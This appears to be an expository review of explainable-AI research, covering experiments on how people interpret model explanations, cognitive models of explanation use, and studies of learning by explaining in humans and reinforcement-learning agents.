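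The prediction test has a further weakness when explanations are meant to help people make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against relying on ratings or on tasks that stand in for the real one, such as predicting the AI's output. A loan officer, for example, has to judge who will repay, which may require disagreeing with the AI.

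### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured both prediction and decisions in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others saw one with eight. Some could see the fixed amounts, while others saw the model as a black box. The researchers chose the apartments and adjusted the models so that both models gave the same estimate for nearly every apartment, so any difference between the groups had to come from how they presented the model.

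In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst, below even the black-box groups. But people who saw the workings of the two-feature model followed its estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Participants in every group would have been more accurate on average if they had just accepted the model's estimate.

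The researchers also included two apartments that the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and nothing for bedrooms. The first was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't, even though the workings showed the cause of the error. The second was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price most accurately, and those with a transparent model did worse than those with a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

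The later experiments suggest that participants overlooked the extra bathrooms because they were busy with the numbers, rather than because understanding the model made them trust it too much. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those with a transparent model became better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers added a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared. For a bank, this suggests that a loan officer should make her own estimate before seeing the model's, and that the software should flag unusual applications.

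In another house-price experiment, reported in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people feature weights, an ordinary counterfactual, a counterfactual with a range of values, or no explanation. In the loan example, an ordinary counterfactual might say "with debts of £3,500, you would have got the loan", while one with a range might say "with debts of anything from £1,000 to £3,500". Participants first estimated house prices while they could see the AI's figure and any explanation. Only those who saw ranges did significantly better than those without explanations. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior.

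The researchers also treat these estimates as a measure of how well people understood the model, which is doubtful. When the AI's figure was no longer on the screen and participants had to predict it, no group did better than any other. In the last part, participants chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, and those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often. They may also have done better at the start because they stayed closer to its figure. Relying on the AI was mostly sensible, because participants who relied on themselves tended to make larger errors, but it doesn't show that participants could tell when the AI was wrong. The extra reliance also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

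*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people did better with an AI's help than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Explanations made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about people working with the latest systems. The apartment study found the same pattern for ordinary apartments. The model alone did better than people with a model, who did better than people without one. To beat the model, people would have had to recognise its mistakes and otherwise leave its estimates alone.

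### Predicting a complicated algorithm

It might seem that people can only predict systems with simple workings. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that what matters is whether the system's behaviour matches a concept that people already have. They set three conditions:

- The concept must be available, which means that it comes readily to mind when people look at what the algorithm does.
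- It must be compact, so that people can hold it in mind as a single idea.
- It must be aligned, in that people who apply the concept themselves get the same results as the algorithm.

They tested this with 25 algorithms that rank social media posts, and assigned about 50 of their 1,250 participants to each. Participants saw a feed of political posts, ordered from the algorithm's highest-ranked to its lowest, with no explanation of the ranking. After some practice questions with feedback, they saw new pairs of posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher.

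Some of the algorithms were very simple. One counted words such as "I" and "my", a compact and aligned concept, but one that few people think of when they look at a political feed. Others were complicated inside but easy to describe. One of these used the language model GPT-4o to score how factual each post sounded, and it met all three conditions. An algorithm that favoured good writing in popular posts and bad writing in the rest was not compact. One that ranked posts by likes after adding random noise to the counts was not aligned.

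Participants were right 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm in the first set and at most 61.6% for every algorithm in the second. The main difficulty was finding the right concept. Participants who described the algorithm completely correctly were right 97.5% of the time, but 44% of participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and views believed that it used them.

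Popowski and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for prediction. They decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and they picked clear examples. They also paired posts from opposite ends of the ranking, which makes prediction easier. The drinkers in the SafeLimit experiments were close to the legal limit, so the lower scores in those experiments don't mean that people understood the app less well.

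The experiment also shows that people can score well on a prediction test with the wrong mental model. Two people assigned to the pronoun algorithm got nearly everything right by placing lower any posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old. Their rule happened to fit the posts in the study and would presumably fail on others. To find out whether people have the right mental model, researchers therefore need either to ask them to describe it or to test them on cases where the likely wrong rules give different answers from the algorithm.

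The results suggest that people may benefit most from being told which concept to look for. Someone who learns that a feed ranks posts by the number of first-person pronouns could probably predict its rankings at once. Helping people predict an algorithm that combines several unrelated concepts, as the bank's network may well do, would be harder because they would still have to work out how the algorithm weighs those concepts against one another.

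### Crowd workers and professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public who did short tasks online for a few pounds or dollars. The SafeLimit prediction test took about 28 minutes, and the participants weren't deciding whether they themselves could drive. People who use a social media feed form their ideas about it over weeks or months, and the feed may change during that time. A refused applicant has much more reason to read her letter carefully than a crowd worker does.

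It is unclear whether experts would benefit more from explanations than novices. An estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. When the apps in Byrne's experiments made correct decisions, people did six to ten percentage points better on alcohol, a familiar subject, than on chemicals, so results from novices may not apply to experts. But participants who knew the subject also kept predicting that an app would make sensible decisions when it was making absurd ones, and experts may do the same.

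Kaur and colleagues studied the people who build such systems. They gave data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than a certain salary, and visual tools for seeing how it worked. The tools seemed to encourage quick judgements. Many of the data scientists decided that the model was adequate because they could think of a plausible explanation for what the visualizations showed.

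## Mathematical models of how a person reads an explanation

Counterfactual explanations slightly improved people's predictions of the SafeLimit app's output. The experiment measured this effect but didn't show how people used the explanations, so a bank can't tell from it whether counterfactuals would also help people predict a loan system, or a system with fifty inputs instead of five. Results of this kind can also conflict. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes some experiments in which people predicted an AI system better with if-then rules, and others in which they did better with feature weights.

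More experiments would help only to a limited extent, because ten methods of explanation, five tasks and three kinds of user already make 150 combinations, and researchers keep inventing new methods. In *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller (2020) agreed with Miller that explanations generally had no basis in psychological theory. With Hoffman, Klein and others, Mueller proposed a mathematical model of a user who learns in two ways, by adjusting a mental model a little after feedback and by rebuilding it to test a new idea.

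A model of the recipient predicts what a person will conclude from an explanation, even one that nobody has tried yet, and experiments can show which of the model's assumptions are wrong. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, object to instead training a neural network to imitate participants' answers, because this would use one black box to explain another and the network might fail on explanations unlike those in its training data.

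### Expecting the AI to agree

In Yang, Folke and Shafto's own theory of how people read saliency maps, people start by assuming that the AI will classify a picture as they would, which the researchers call belief projection. They then compare the AI's saliency map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label. If the AI's map looks like the one they would have drawn for "quill", they become more confident that the AI chose that label.

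The theory combines these two steps with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) *P*(*c*′ | *x*)

Here *x* is the picture, *c* is a label and *e* is the saliency map. The prior, *P*(*c* | *x*), is how likely the person thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI chose label *c*. The likelihood, *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*), is the probability that the person would have given this map as a reason for that label. The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels under consideration.

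The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the person's own:

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* · exp[−*λ*(1 − similarity)]

Similarity runs from 0, when the bright regions of the two maps don't overlap, to 1, when the maps match. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1987 law of generalisation. Shepard found that people's tendency to apply what they have learned about one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two things become less alike. Someone who gets ill from one kind of berry will avoid berries that look almost the same, but will be less wary of ones that look somewhat different. The number *λ* sets how fast this tendency falls, and is the only number in the theory that the researchers adjust to fit their data.

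Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a viewer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the AI labelled a photograph "toaster" and a 0.3 chance that the label was "quill". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map she would have drawn for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill", and *λ* is 4. The likelihood is 4 × exp(−3.2), or about 0.16, for "toaster" and 4 × exp(−0.8), or about 1.80, for "quill". (These are densities, so they can be greater than 1.) Multiplying by the priors gives 0.11 and 0.54, so the probability of "quill" rises from 0.3 to 0.54/0.65, or about 0.83.

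With two labels, the calculation reduces to multiplying the prior odds by exp[*λ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)], where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two similarities. A map that is equally similar to both of the viewer's own maps therefore leaves her odds unchanged, however faithful it is. This fits the finding that a good explanation cites something that would not also explain the alternative.

The formula also gives an odd result for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Hardly anyone would draw a map that highlighted the tag, so both similarities would be close to zero and the viewer's beliefs should barely change. A real viewer might well conclude that the classifier was relying on something absurd, but the theory cannot represent this conclusion because it models only her choice between labels.

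### A test with 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They chose 89 photographs, 30 that the classifier had labeled correctly and 59 that it had labeled wrongly. Participants saw two possible labels for each photograph and said which one they thought the classifier had chosen. One label was always correct. The other was the wrong label the classifier had chosen or, if it had chosen correctly, a label it often confused with the correct one.

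A control group of 41 people answered without any explanation, and their average answer for each photograph became the prior. Another 137 people drew around the regions that mattered for one label or the other, and the researchers averaged these drawings to get the maps that people would have produced themselves. The researchers then tested whether the theory could predict the answers of a third group of 46 people, who saw the AI's saliency maps.

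The control group chose the correct label 73% of the time, although the AI had been right only about a third of the time. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence of belief projection. But people find such photographs easy to label, so their own label was nearly always the correct one. The result would look the same if participants had just heard that image classifiers are usually right.

Saliency maps helped people spot the AI's mistakes a little. For photographs that the AI had misclassified, the share of correct predictions rose from 33% to 47%, still slightly worse than a coin toss. For photographs that it had classified correctly, the share fell from 86% to 83%. The maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs.

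The theory predicted which photographs people would find easy and hard. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the explanation group's scores, where 1 would mean that both put the photographs in the same order. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and some of the agreement must come from the control group's answers, which the theory takes as its starting point. Their planned comparisons with simpler models are better evidence that the rest of the theory improves the predictions. For each comparison, they fitted *λ* to 88 photographs, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph.

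| Simplified model | What it leaves out | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | The saliency map | 0.014 |
| Pixel differences | A psychologically realistic measure of similarity | 0.005 |
| Symmetrical curve | The steady fall in Shepard's law | 0.015 |

All three did significantly worse than the full theory, though the second only narrowly. The model that violated Shepard's law did no better than the one that didn't use the maps. But it was a weak alternative, because under its symmetrical curve a perfect match is no stronger evidence than a complete mismatch. The comparison shows that people treat similar maps as better evidence, but not that the strength of the evidence has to fall exponentially as similarity decreases.

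### Bayesian teaching

The saliency maps in this experiment came from Bayesian teaching, the mathematical theory of teaching that Shafto had brought to the 2019 symposium. A teacher has a conclusion in mind and favours the examples most likely to lead the learner to it. The probability of choosing example *m* is proportional to *Q*(*c* | *m*) × *p*(*m*), where *Q*(*c* | *m*) is the learner's probability of reaching conclusion *c* after seeing the example, and *p*(*m*) is the example's probability before the teacher considers the learner. Suppose a bank wants to teach its staff that the network penalises recent job changes, and can show them one of two past cases. If the first would convince a new employee with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and *p*(*m*) is the same for both, the teacher should choose the first twice as often.

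To make a saliency map, the program uses partly covered copies of a photograph as the examples. It generates 1,000 random masks, applies each one to the photograph, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities. Regions that tend to be visible when the probability is high appear bright on the map.

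The learner in this calculation was ResNet-50 itself, so the program found regions that were informative to the network, which may not be the most informative to a person. Choosing explanations for people would require a model of how people respond to them, which Yang and colleagues' theory provides.

### Four ways to use feature weights

Yang and colleagues assumed that everyone reads a saliency map in the same way. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, started instead by asking 20 students to think aloud as they used feature weights to predict an AI system's output. Some students saw signed weights, which show how strongly each feature counted and in which direction. Others saw only the sizes. The researchers identified four strategies:

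- Some people ignored the explanation. They learned from feedback which few features seemed to matter and looked only at those.
- Some looked at the features with the largest weights in the current case, and tried to remember an earlier case with similar values.
- Some added up the weights for and against each label. People who saw only the sizes had to work out the directions from experience.
- A few looked for patterns in the weights alone, such as one feature having a larger weight than another, and ignored the features' actual values.

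The last strategy is a misreading, because a feature's importance also depends on its value. A prediction test might show that someone using this strategy did badly without showing why. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that ask people to predict what a model will do, because these tests don't directly establish whether people understood the explanation.

The cognitive model CoAX turns each strategy into a calculation. For strategies that rely on memory, it compares the current case with remembered ones, and each remembered case adds a weight of exp(−*αd*) × *t*^(−0.5) to its own label. Here *d* is the distance between the two cases, *α* is the person's sensitivity to distance and *t* is the time since they saw the remembered case. The first factor is Shepard's exponential again, and the second represents forgetting, so a case from four minutes ago counts half as much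 as an equally similar case from one minute ago.

Rawshan and colleagues then asked 335 people online to predict wine quality, forest types or incomes, with five features in each case. They fitted CoAX to each person's answers, 18 at a time, and chose the strategy that fitted best. They compared it with three standard machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. Lower numbers in this table are better. The first two columns measure how badly a model fits people's answers (guessing at random would score 0.69). The last two use a different scale and add a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

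| What participants saw | CoAX | Best rival | CoAX, with penalty | Best rival, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Sizes only | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed weights | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits best in every row before the penalty. With the penalty, its lead is small in the first two rows, and the neural network fits better for signed weights, although Rawshan and colleagues mark CoAX's score as the best there too. The penalty matters because the researchers tested CoAX on the same answers they had used to fit it. The average scores of simulated CoAX participants closely matched those of real people (correlation 0.988), but this figure also depends on parameters fitted to those people.

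When people could see signed weights, CoAX classified everyone it could match to a strategy as adding up the weights. These people predicted the AI's answers well, but the sum of the weights is roughly the AI's answer, so a high score mainly shows that they could read the display. When the researchers removed the weights, the share who still seemed to use this strategy fell to between 32% and 65%, depending on the dataset. The others went back to watching a few features. Random guessing fit about 14% of participants in the whole study better than any strategy did.

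### Rules or weights

The same researchers built a second model, CoXAM, of how people use explanations made of either weights or rules. The same list of weights or the same decision tree explains every case. After interviewing 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues modelled seven strategies. Three are for predicting the AI's output: doing rough arithmetic with the weights, relying on a general sense of which way each feature affects the output, and following the branches of the tree. The other four are for changing one feature so that the AI gives a different answer. People can work backwards from the weights, estimate the change from their general sense of the features, move a value across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeat an earlier change.

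CoXAM models people as choosing a strategy by weighing accuracy against time. The value of a strategy is *U* − *γT*, where *U* is its probability of success, *T* is the time it takes in seconds and *γ* is the penalty per second. In simulations of people who had seen both weights and rules, following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging the weights by feel took 11.1. As an invented example, suppose that following the tree is right 73% of the time, judging the weights is right 75% of the time, and *γ* is 0.02. The values are then about 0.55 and 0.53, so the slightly less accurate strategy is the better choice. CoXAM selected the tree strategy for the wine data, but that doesn't show that the participants used it, since the researchers inferred most of the participants' strategies from the model.

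In the main experiment, 340 people answered questions about wine or mushrooms. With the explanation on the screen, people given rules predicted the AI's output for mushrooms better than those given weights (78.7% vs. 65.6%). For wine, weights worked better than rules when people had to rely on memory (72.3% vs. 63.9%). The relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a decision tree, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Earlier experiments may have produced conflicting results about rules and weights partly because they used different data and tasks.

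Rules were also harder to remember than weights. When people couldn't see the tree, their accuracy for mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9%, while people who had learned weights did about as well from memory. *See What I Mean?* (2025) models understandability as "an inherent property of the explanation", although its model also includes the reader's knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the mushroom result, because the same tree helped people less when they had to remember it.

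CoXAM reproduced the average accuracy of people's predictions well, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and test condition. For the harder task of changing the AI's answer, the correlation was 0.72. In one case, a much simpler model, which followed the mushroom tree exactly apart from occasional random errors, did better once the researchers allowed for the number of adjustable parameters.

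### Judging a language model by a few answers

People also form beliefs about AI systems without being given an explanation. A business owner who sees a language model summarise a meeting well has to guess whether it can also answer clients' emails. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the human generalisation function as a person's belief, after seeing a model's answer to one question, *x*′, that the model will answer another question, *x*, correctly.

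In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. For most pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would lead people to change it. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks, from law to arithmetic.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of the two questions whether people would change their minds. Between a test pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT scored the former higher 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggested that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one.

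These beliefs matter because people rely on them to decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But suppose users correctly believe that the first can only do arithmetic, and wrongly believe that the second can do all three. They will ask the first only arithmetic questions, and it will always be right. If they ask the second equal numbers of all three types, it will be right only two-thirds of the time.

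The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models. GPT-4 met people's expectations best when mistakes were no worse than missed opportunities, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When mistakes were so harmful that a user would need to be 99% confident, it came last. But the scores in that condition ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs, so the reversal is weak evidence that more capable models cause more overconfidence. All eight models are old, and the researchers expect people's beliefs to change with experience.

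Some later research supports belief projection. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people project themselves onto generative AI. It also describes Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for a language model too. Their finding is more direct evidence than the 73% in the photograph experiment because it concerns how people judge difficulty, not just whether they expect the AI to be right.

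### What the models leave out

None of these models would work for the loan applicant without changes. Yang and colleagues' theory covers saliency maps, and it needs a new set of drawings for every photograph. CoAX and CoXAM cover choices between two labels based on five or six features. In both studies, the researchers hid the labels' meanings, calling a wine "Type 1" instead of "low quality", to keep participants' existing beliefs from affecting the results. But an applicant has strong beliefs about what a bank should consider, and belief projection may affect how she reads her weights. The participants were also a selected group, since 300 others had failed CoXAM's comprehension questions and 165 had failed CoAX's.

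The conclusions people draw from an explanation may be false even if a model predicts them perfectly. Yang and colleagues' formula uses the saliency map, people's drawings and their prior beliefs, but no information about how the classifier works, so it would make the same prediction if the map were faked.

This becomes a practical problem if designers use such a model to choose explanations. Suppose a classifier has labelled a picture "horse" because of a copyright tag, and a program looks for the map that will best convince viewers that the label was "horse". According to the formula, a map will work well if it closely resembles the one people would draw themselves, with the animal highlighted and the tag left dark. Viewers would then predict the label correctly but be wrong about the reason for it.

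Rawshan and colleagues suggest that developers could train explanation methods on the responses of simulated users. They warn that relying on prediction scores alone could have unintended consequences, and they want studies with real people to check the results. Researchers running those studies would not catch the false horse map if they only asked viewers for the label, so designers would still need to check each explanation against the network first.

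## Experiments on learning by explaining

People who explain something to themselves while they study it often learn it better than people who only read it. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect and have found it with physics problems, biology texts and children's understanding of number. Williams and Lombrozo (2010) point out in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* that the benefit is greatest on problems that go beyond the material people studied. A loan officer who watches her bank's neural network make decisions might learn more about it if she tries to explain each decision to herself. The effect also suggests that a neural network could learn better from explanations than from examples alone.

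### Pointy feet and flat feet

Researchers have several theories of why explaining helps. One is that it makes people pay more attention, and another is that it shows them gaps in what they know. Williams and Lombrozo think explaining makes people look for broad patterns, because a good explanation shows that something is an instance of a pattern. For example, saying that Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from somebody shows that his cold fits a pattern that accounts for many other illnesses.

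They tested this with pictures of eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight correctly. Every robot's feet had a different geometric shape, but all the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones. The foot rule was harder to notice, but it sorted all eight correctly.

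In the first experiment, participants looked at each robot for 50 seconds and had a sheet showing all eight. Half typed an explanation of why the robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. They then sorted new robots, including some with foot shapes they had never seen, and said how they thought the two types differed. Two further experiments compared explaining with thinking aloud and with studying however participants liked.

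| Comparison task | Explainers who reported the foot rule | Others who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Free study | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Attention to the feet doesn't account for the difference, because the describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did. But the describers tended to write about particular shapes, such as triangles, while the explainers used more abstract words such as "pointy". More than half of the describers settled on body shape. The describers were also better than the explainers at recognising the robots that fitted the body rule.

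Asking people to explain the categories might also have revealed that there was a rule to find. In the second and third experiments, all the participants knew they would have to sort new robots later. In the third, Williams and Lombrozo also asked how likely it was that a single feature separated the two types. The explainers' average answer was 38% and the other group's was 42%, so the instruction to explain doesn't seem to have worked as a hint. Most of the explainers in every experiment still missed the foot rule.

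Explaining could help people think of the right rule or recognise that it is right once they have thought of it. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* describes a later experiment that measured these effects separately and found that explaining helps people think of hypotheses.

### When the pattern has exceptions

The foot rule had no exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) predicted that explaining would impair learning if the most obvious pattern had exceptions. They asked 240 people to learn whether each of ten vehicles was a "Dax" or a "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour and a clue about climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "made in Africa". For half the participants, every Dax suited cold places and every Kez suited warm ones. For the others, two of the ten clues pointed the wrong way, and the researchers changed which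 two in each round. These participants could only get every vehicle right by memorising the colours.

People classified a vehicle, saw the right answer, and then either explained it or thought aloud. They continued until they had classified all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds. When the climate clues were misleading, 52% of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the clues were reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant. In both versions, the explainers ended up knowing the climate clues better and the colours worse.

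A second experiment, with 164 people, had a similar result. Participants learned which of ten imaginary people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this, either perfectly or with two exceptions each, and participants could also memorise names and faces. The control group expected to give explanations later, so both groups had reason to think explanations existed. Explaining during study led to more errors only when there were exceptions. The increase was significant for the exceptions, and it persisted into the fifth and last round.

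Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to elicit the harm. They note that ignoring exceptions can be sensible, because an unusual case may be noise. But exceptions matter when the aim is to understand an AI system. Suppose the bank's network usually refuses people who have just changed jobs, but accepts a few with an unusual combination of other features. A loan officer who explained each decision to herself might learn the usual pattern sooner, but misremember or overlook the cases that break it. This is an extrapolation, because the participants in these experiments weren't studying an AI system.

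### Training a network to predict explanations

Andrew Lampinen, another of the Birkbeck panellists, has tested whether explanations help machines to learn. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. The agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. The objects differed in colour, texture, position and either shape or size, but only one object was unique, and only in one of these respects. For example, one might be green and the other three purple, while two were solid-coloured and two striped. The agent therefore had to compare all four objects to find the right one.

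During training, a program that knew the answer produced short explanations. Some named the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent. Others came after the agent chose an object and gave the reason the choice was right or wrong, for example that other objects had the same shape. The agent had to predict these explanations rather than receive them as input. The training procedure added a penalty based on −Σ log *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the probability the agent assigned to each word *w* of the correct explanation. The same network learned to predict the words and choose the object, so it could use what it learned from one task in the other. The agent needed no explanations after training.

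Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both the flat and three-dimensional versions of the room. Without explanations, agents did little better than chance in three dimensions. In the flat version, they learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but not shape or texture. Like the people who described robots and settled on body shape, these agents may have missed a better feature because they had found an easy one that worked some of the time.

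Explanations also affected how the agents generalised. In another set of training rooms, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any of the three. The rewards were identical whichever explanations an agent received, or if it received none. The researchers then tested the agents out of distribution, in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same was true for colour and texture.

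The hardest task required the agents to run experiments. Only one feature counted in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which, using a "magic wand" that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. A fourth trial, without the wand, carried ten times the reward. Agents trained on rewards alone failed to learn the task, but those that also predicted explanations succeeded. The explanations named the feature that counted, which helped a good deal during training, but the agents couldn't see them during the test and still had to discover the feature with the wand.

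### True statements that explain nothing

Lampinen and colleagues define an explanation as a statement that connects the situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" qualifies, but "the oven is silver" doesn't if the colour is irrelevant. To test whether any additional text would have helped, they gave some agents statements that matched the objects in the room but were unrelated to what the agent was doing at the time. These agents learned the basic task much more slowly than agents with proper explanations, and never learned to experiment with the wand. Statements drawn at random from any room gave no benefit.

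The amount of information didn't explain the benefit either. In the flat version, all the agents also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which contains far more information than a sentence, but this was not enough for the agents without explanations. Supplying the explanations as input didn't help, and it even reduced the benefit of predicting them, presumably because the agents could just copy the words. These comparisons are careful but small, with two to five agents in each condition.

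The finding about input may not apply to other systems. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) tested whether retrieving past explanations would help a language model solve a new problem. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Hase and Bansal found some benefit from retrieval, but none from training models to produce explanations. This is nearly the opposite of the result with the agents, so the best way to use an explanation probably depends on the system and the task.

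Lampinen describes a follow-up with language models in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. A language model can pick up a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The researchers added an explanation after the answer to each example. For comparison, they tried true statements that explained nothing, and the same explanations attached to the wrong problems. The second control isolates the match between explanation and problem, because the prompt still contains exactly the same explanations. Lampinen reports that real explanations helped in a way that the alternatives did not.

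### Teaching people a machine's rules

Explanations can also go from the machine to a human learner. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people rules that a program called MIPlain had learned by playing noughts and crosses. Many people already play that game well, so the researchers disguised it as a game about islands. Players took turns occupying nine territories, and won by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses.

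MIPlain's rules use the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. There were rules for three types of position:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make two pairs at once and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can only block one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a single pair so that the opponent has to block it, and choose it so that the two-move rule then applies.

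Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on nine, and answered another 15. Everyone saw the right answers during practice, and half also saw explanations based on MIPlain's rules, in words and pictures. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people recruited online. The explanations improved performance on positions winnable in two moves and made no difference on positions winnable in one. On positions winnable in three, the people who had seen explanations got worse.

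Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule falls inside the window if it is simple enough to learn and saves the learner some work.

They measure how hard a rule is to learn by the number of possible rules a learner would have to search through. A rule consists of *n* clauses, each of which follows one of *m* templates. If a clause has a conclusion and up to *j* conditions, and *p* concepts are available to fill each place, there are *m* × *p*^(*j*+1) possible clauses and

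*B* = *m*^*n* × *p*^((*j*+1)*n*)

possible rules. In this game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2. The researchers estimated that the online participants could manage two clauses, which gives 1,024 possible rules, and that a group of students could manage four, which gives about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses, so the formula gives about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues predict that a rule beyond the learner's limit does harm, and they suggest that people learned only part of this one.

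They measure the work of using a rule by counting the symbols a person would have to process to apply it. They compare this with the count for solving the problem using only the legal moves and the definition of a win. The two-move rule requires less processing because a player who looks for pairs doesn't have to work through the opponent's replies. The one-move rule doesn't reduce the processing, which would explain why it didn't help.

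The theory fits these results, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiment used only three types of position, and the researchers used what other participants wrote about the same game to estimate how many clauses people could manage. They also left out people whose initial scores were especially high or low. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. Still, the drop in performance suggests that a correct explanation can do harm. If a bank gave its staff an accurate seven-part rule for predicting what the network will do, they might end up worse at it than if they had only practised.

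Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, propose that designers treat people who receive explanations as learners from the start. A designer would first decide what the person should be able to do, then how to test it, and only then what to show them. The paper sketches an exercise for social workers who use a program that scores reports of child maltreatment, in which the workers guess the program's score and get immediate feedback. The proposal has not yet been tested, but it allows for practice over time, which a single explanation does not.

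### Learning by thinking

The people who explained the robots to themselves received no more information than those who described the robots. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo (2024) groups self-explanation with mental simulation, comparison by analogy, and reasoning as ways people learn without observing anything new. Galileo, for instance, reached conclusions about gravity by imagining situations.

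A person who has never counted the windows in her house can shut her eyes, picture each room, and count them. She already had the information, but not in a form that answered the question. Lombrozo gives a similar explanation of how people can learn by thinking, which seems paradoxical because they are learning from what is already in their minds. People have limited mental resources and can't tell in advance which questions they will face, so they have to build the representations they need "on demand", and thinking helps them do it.

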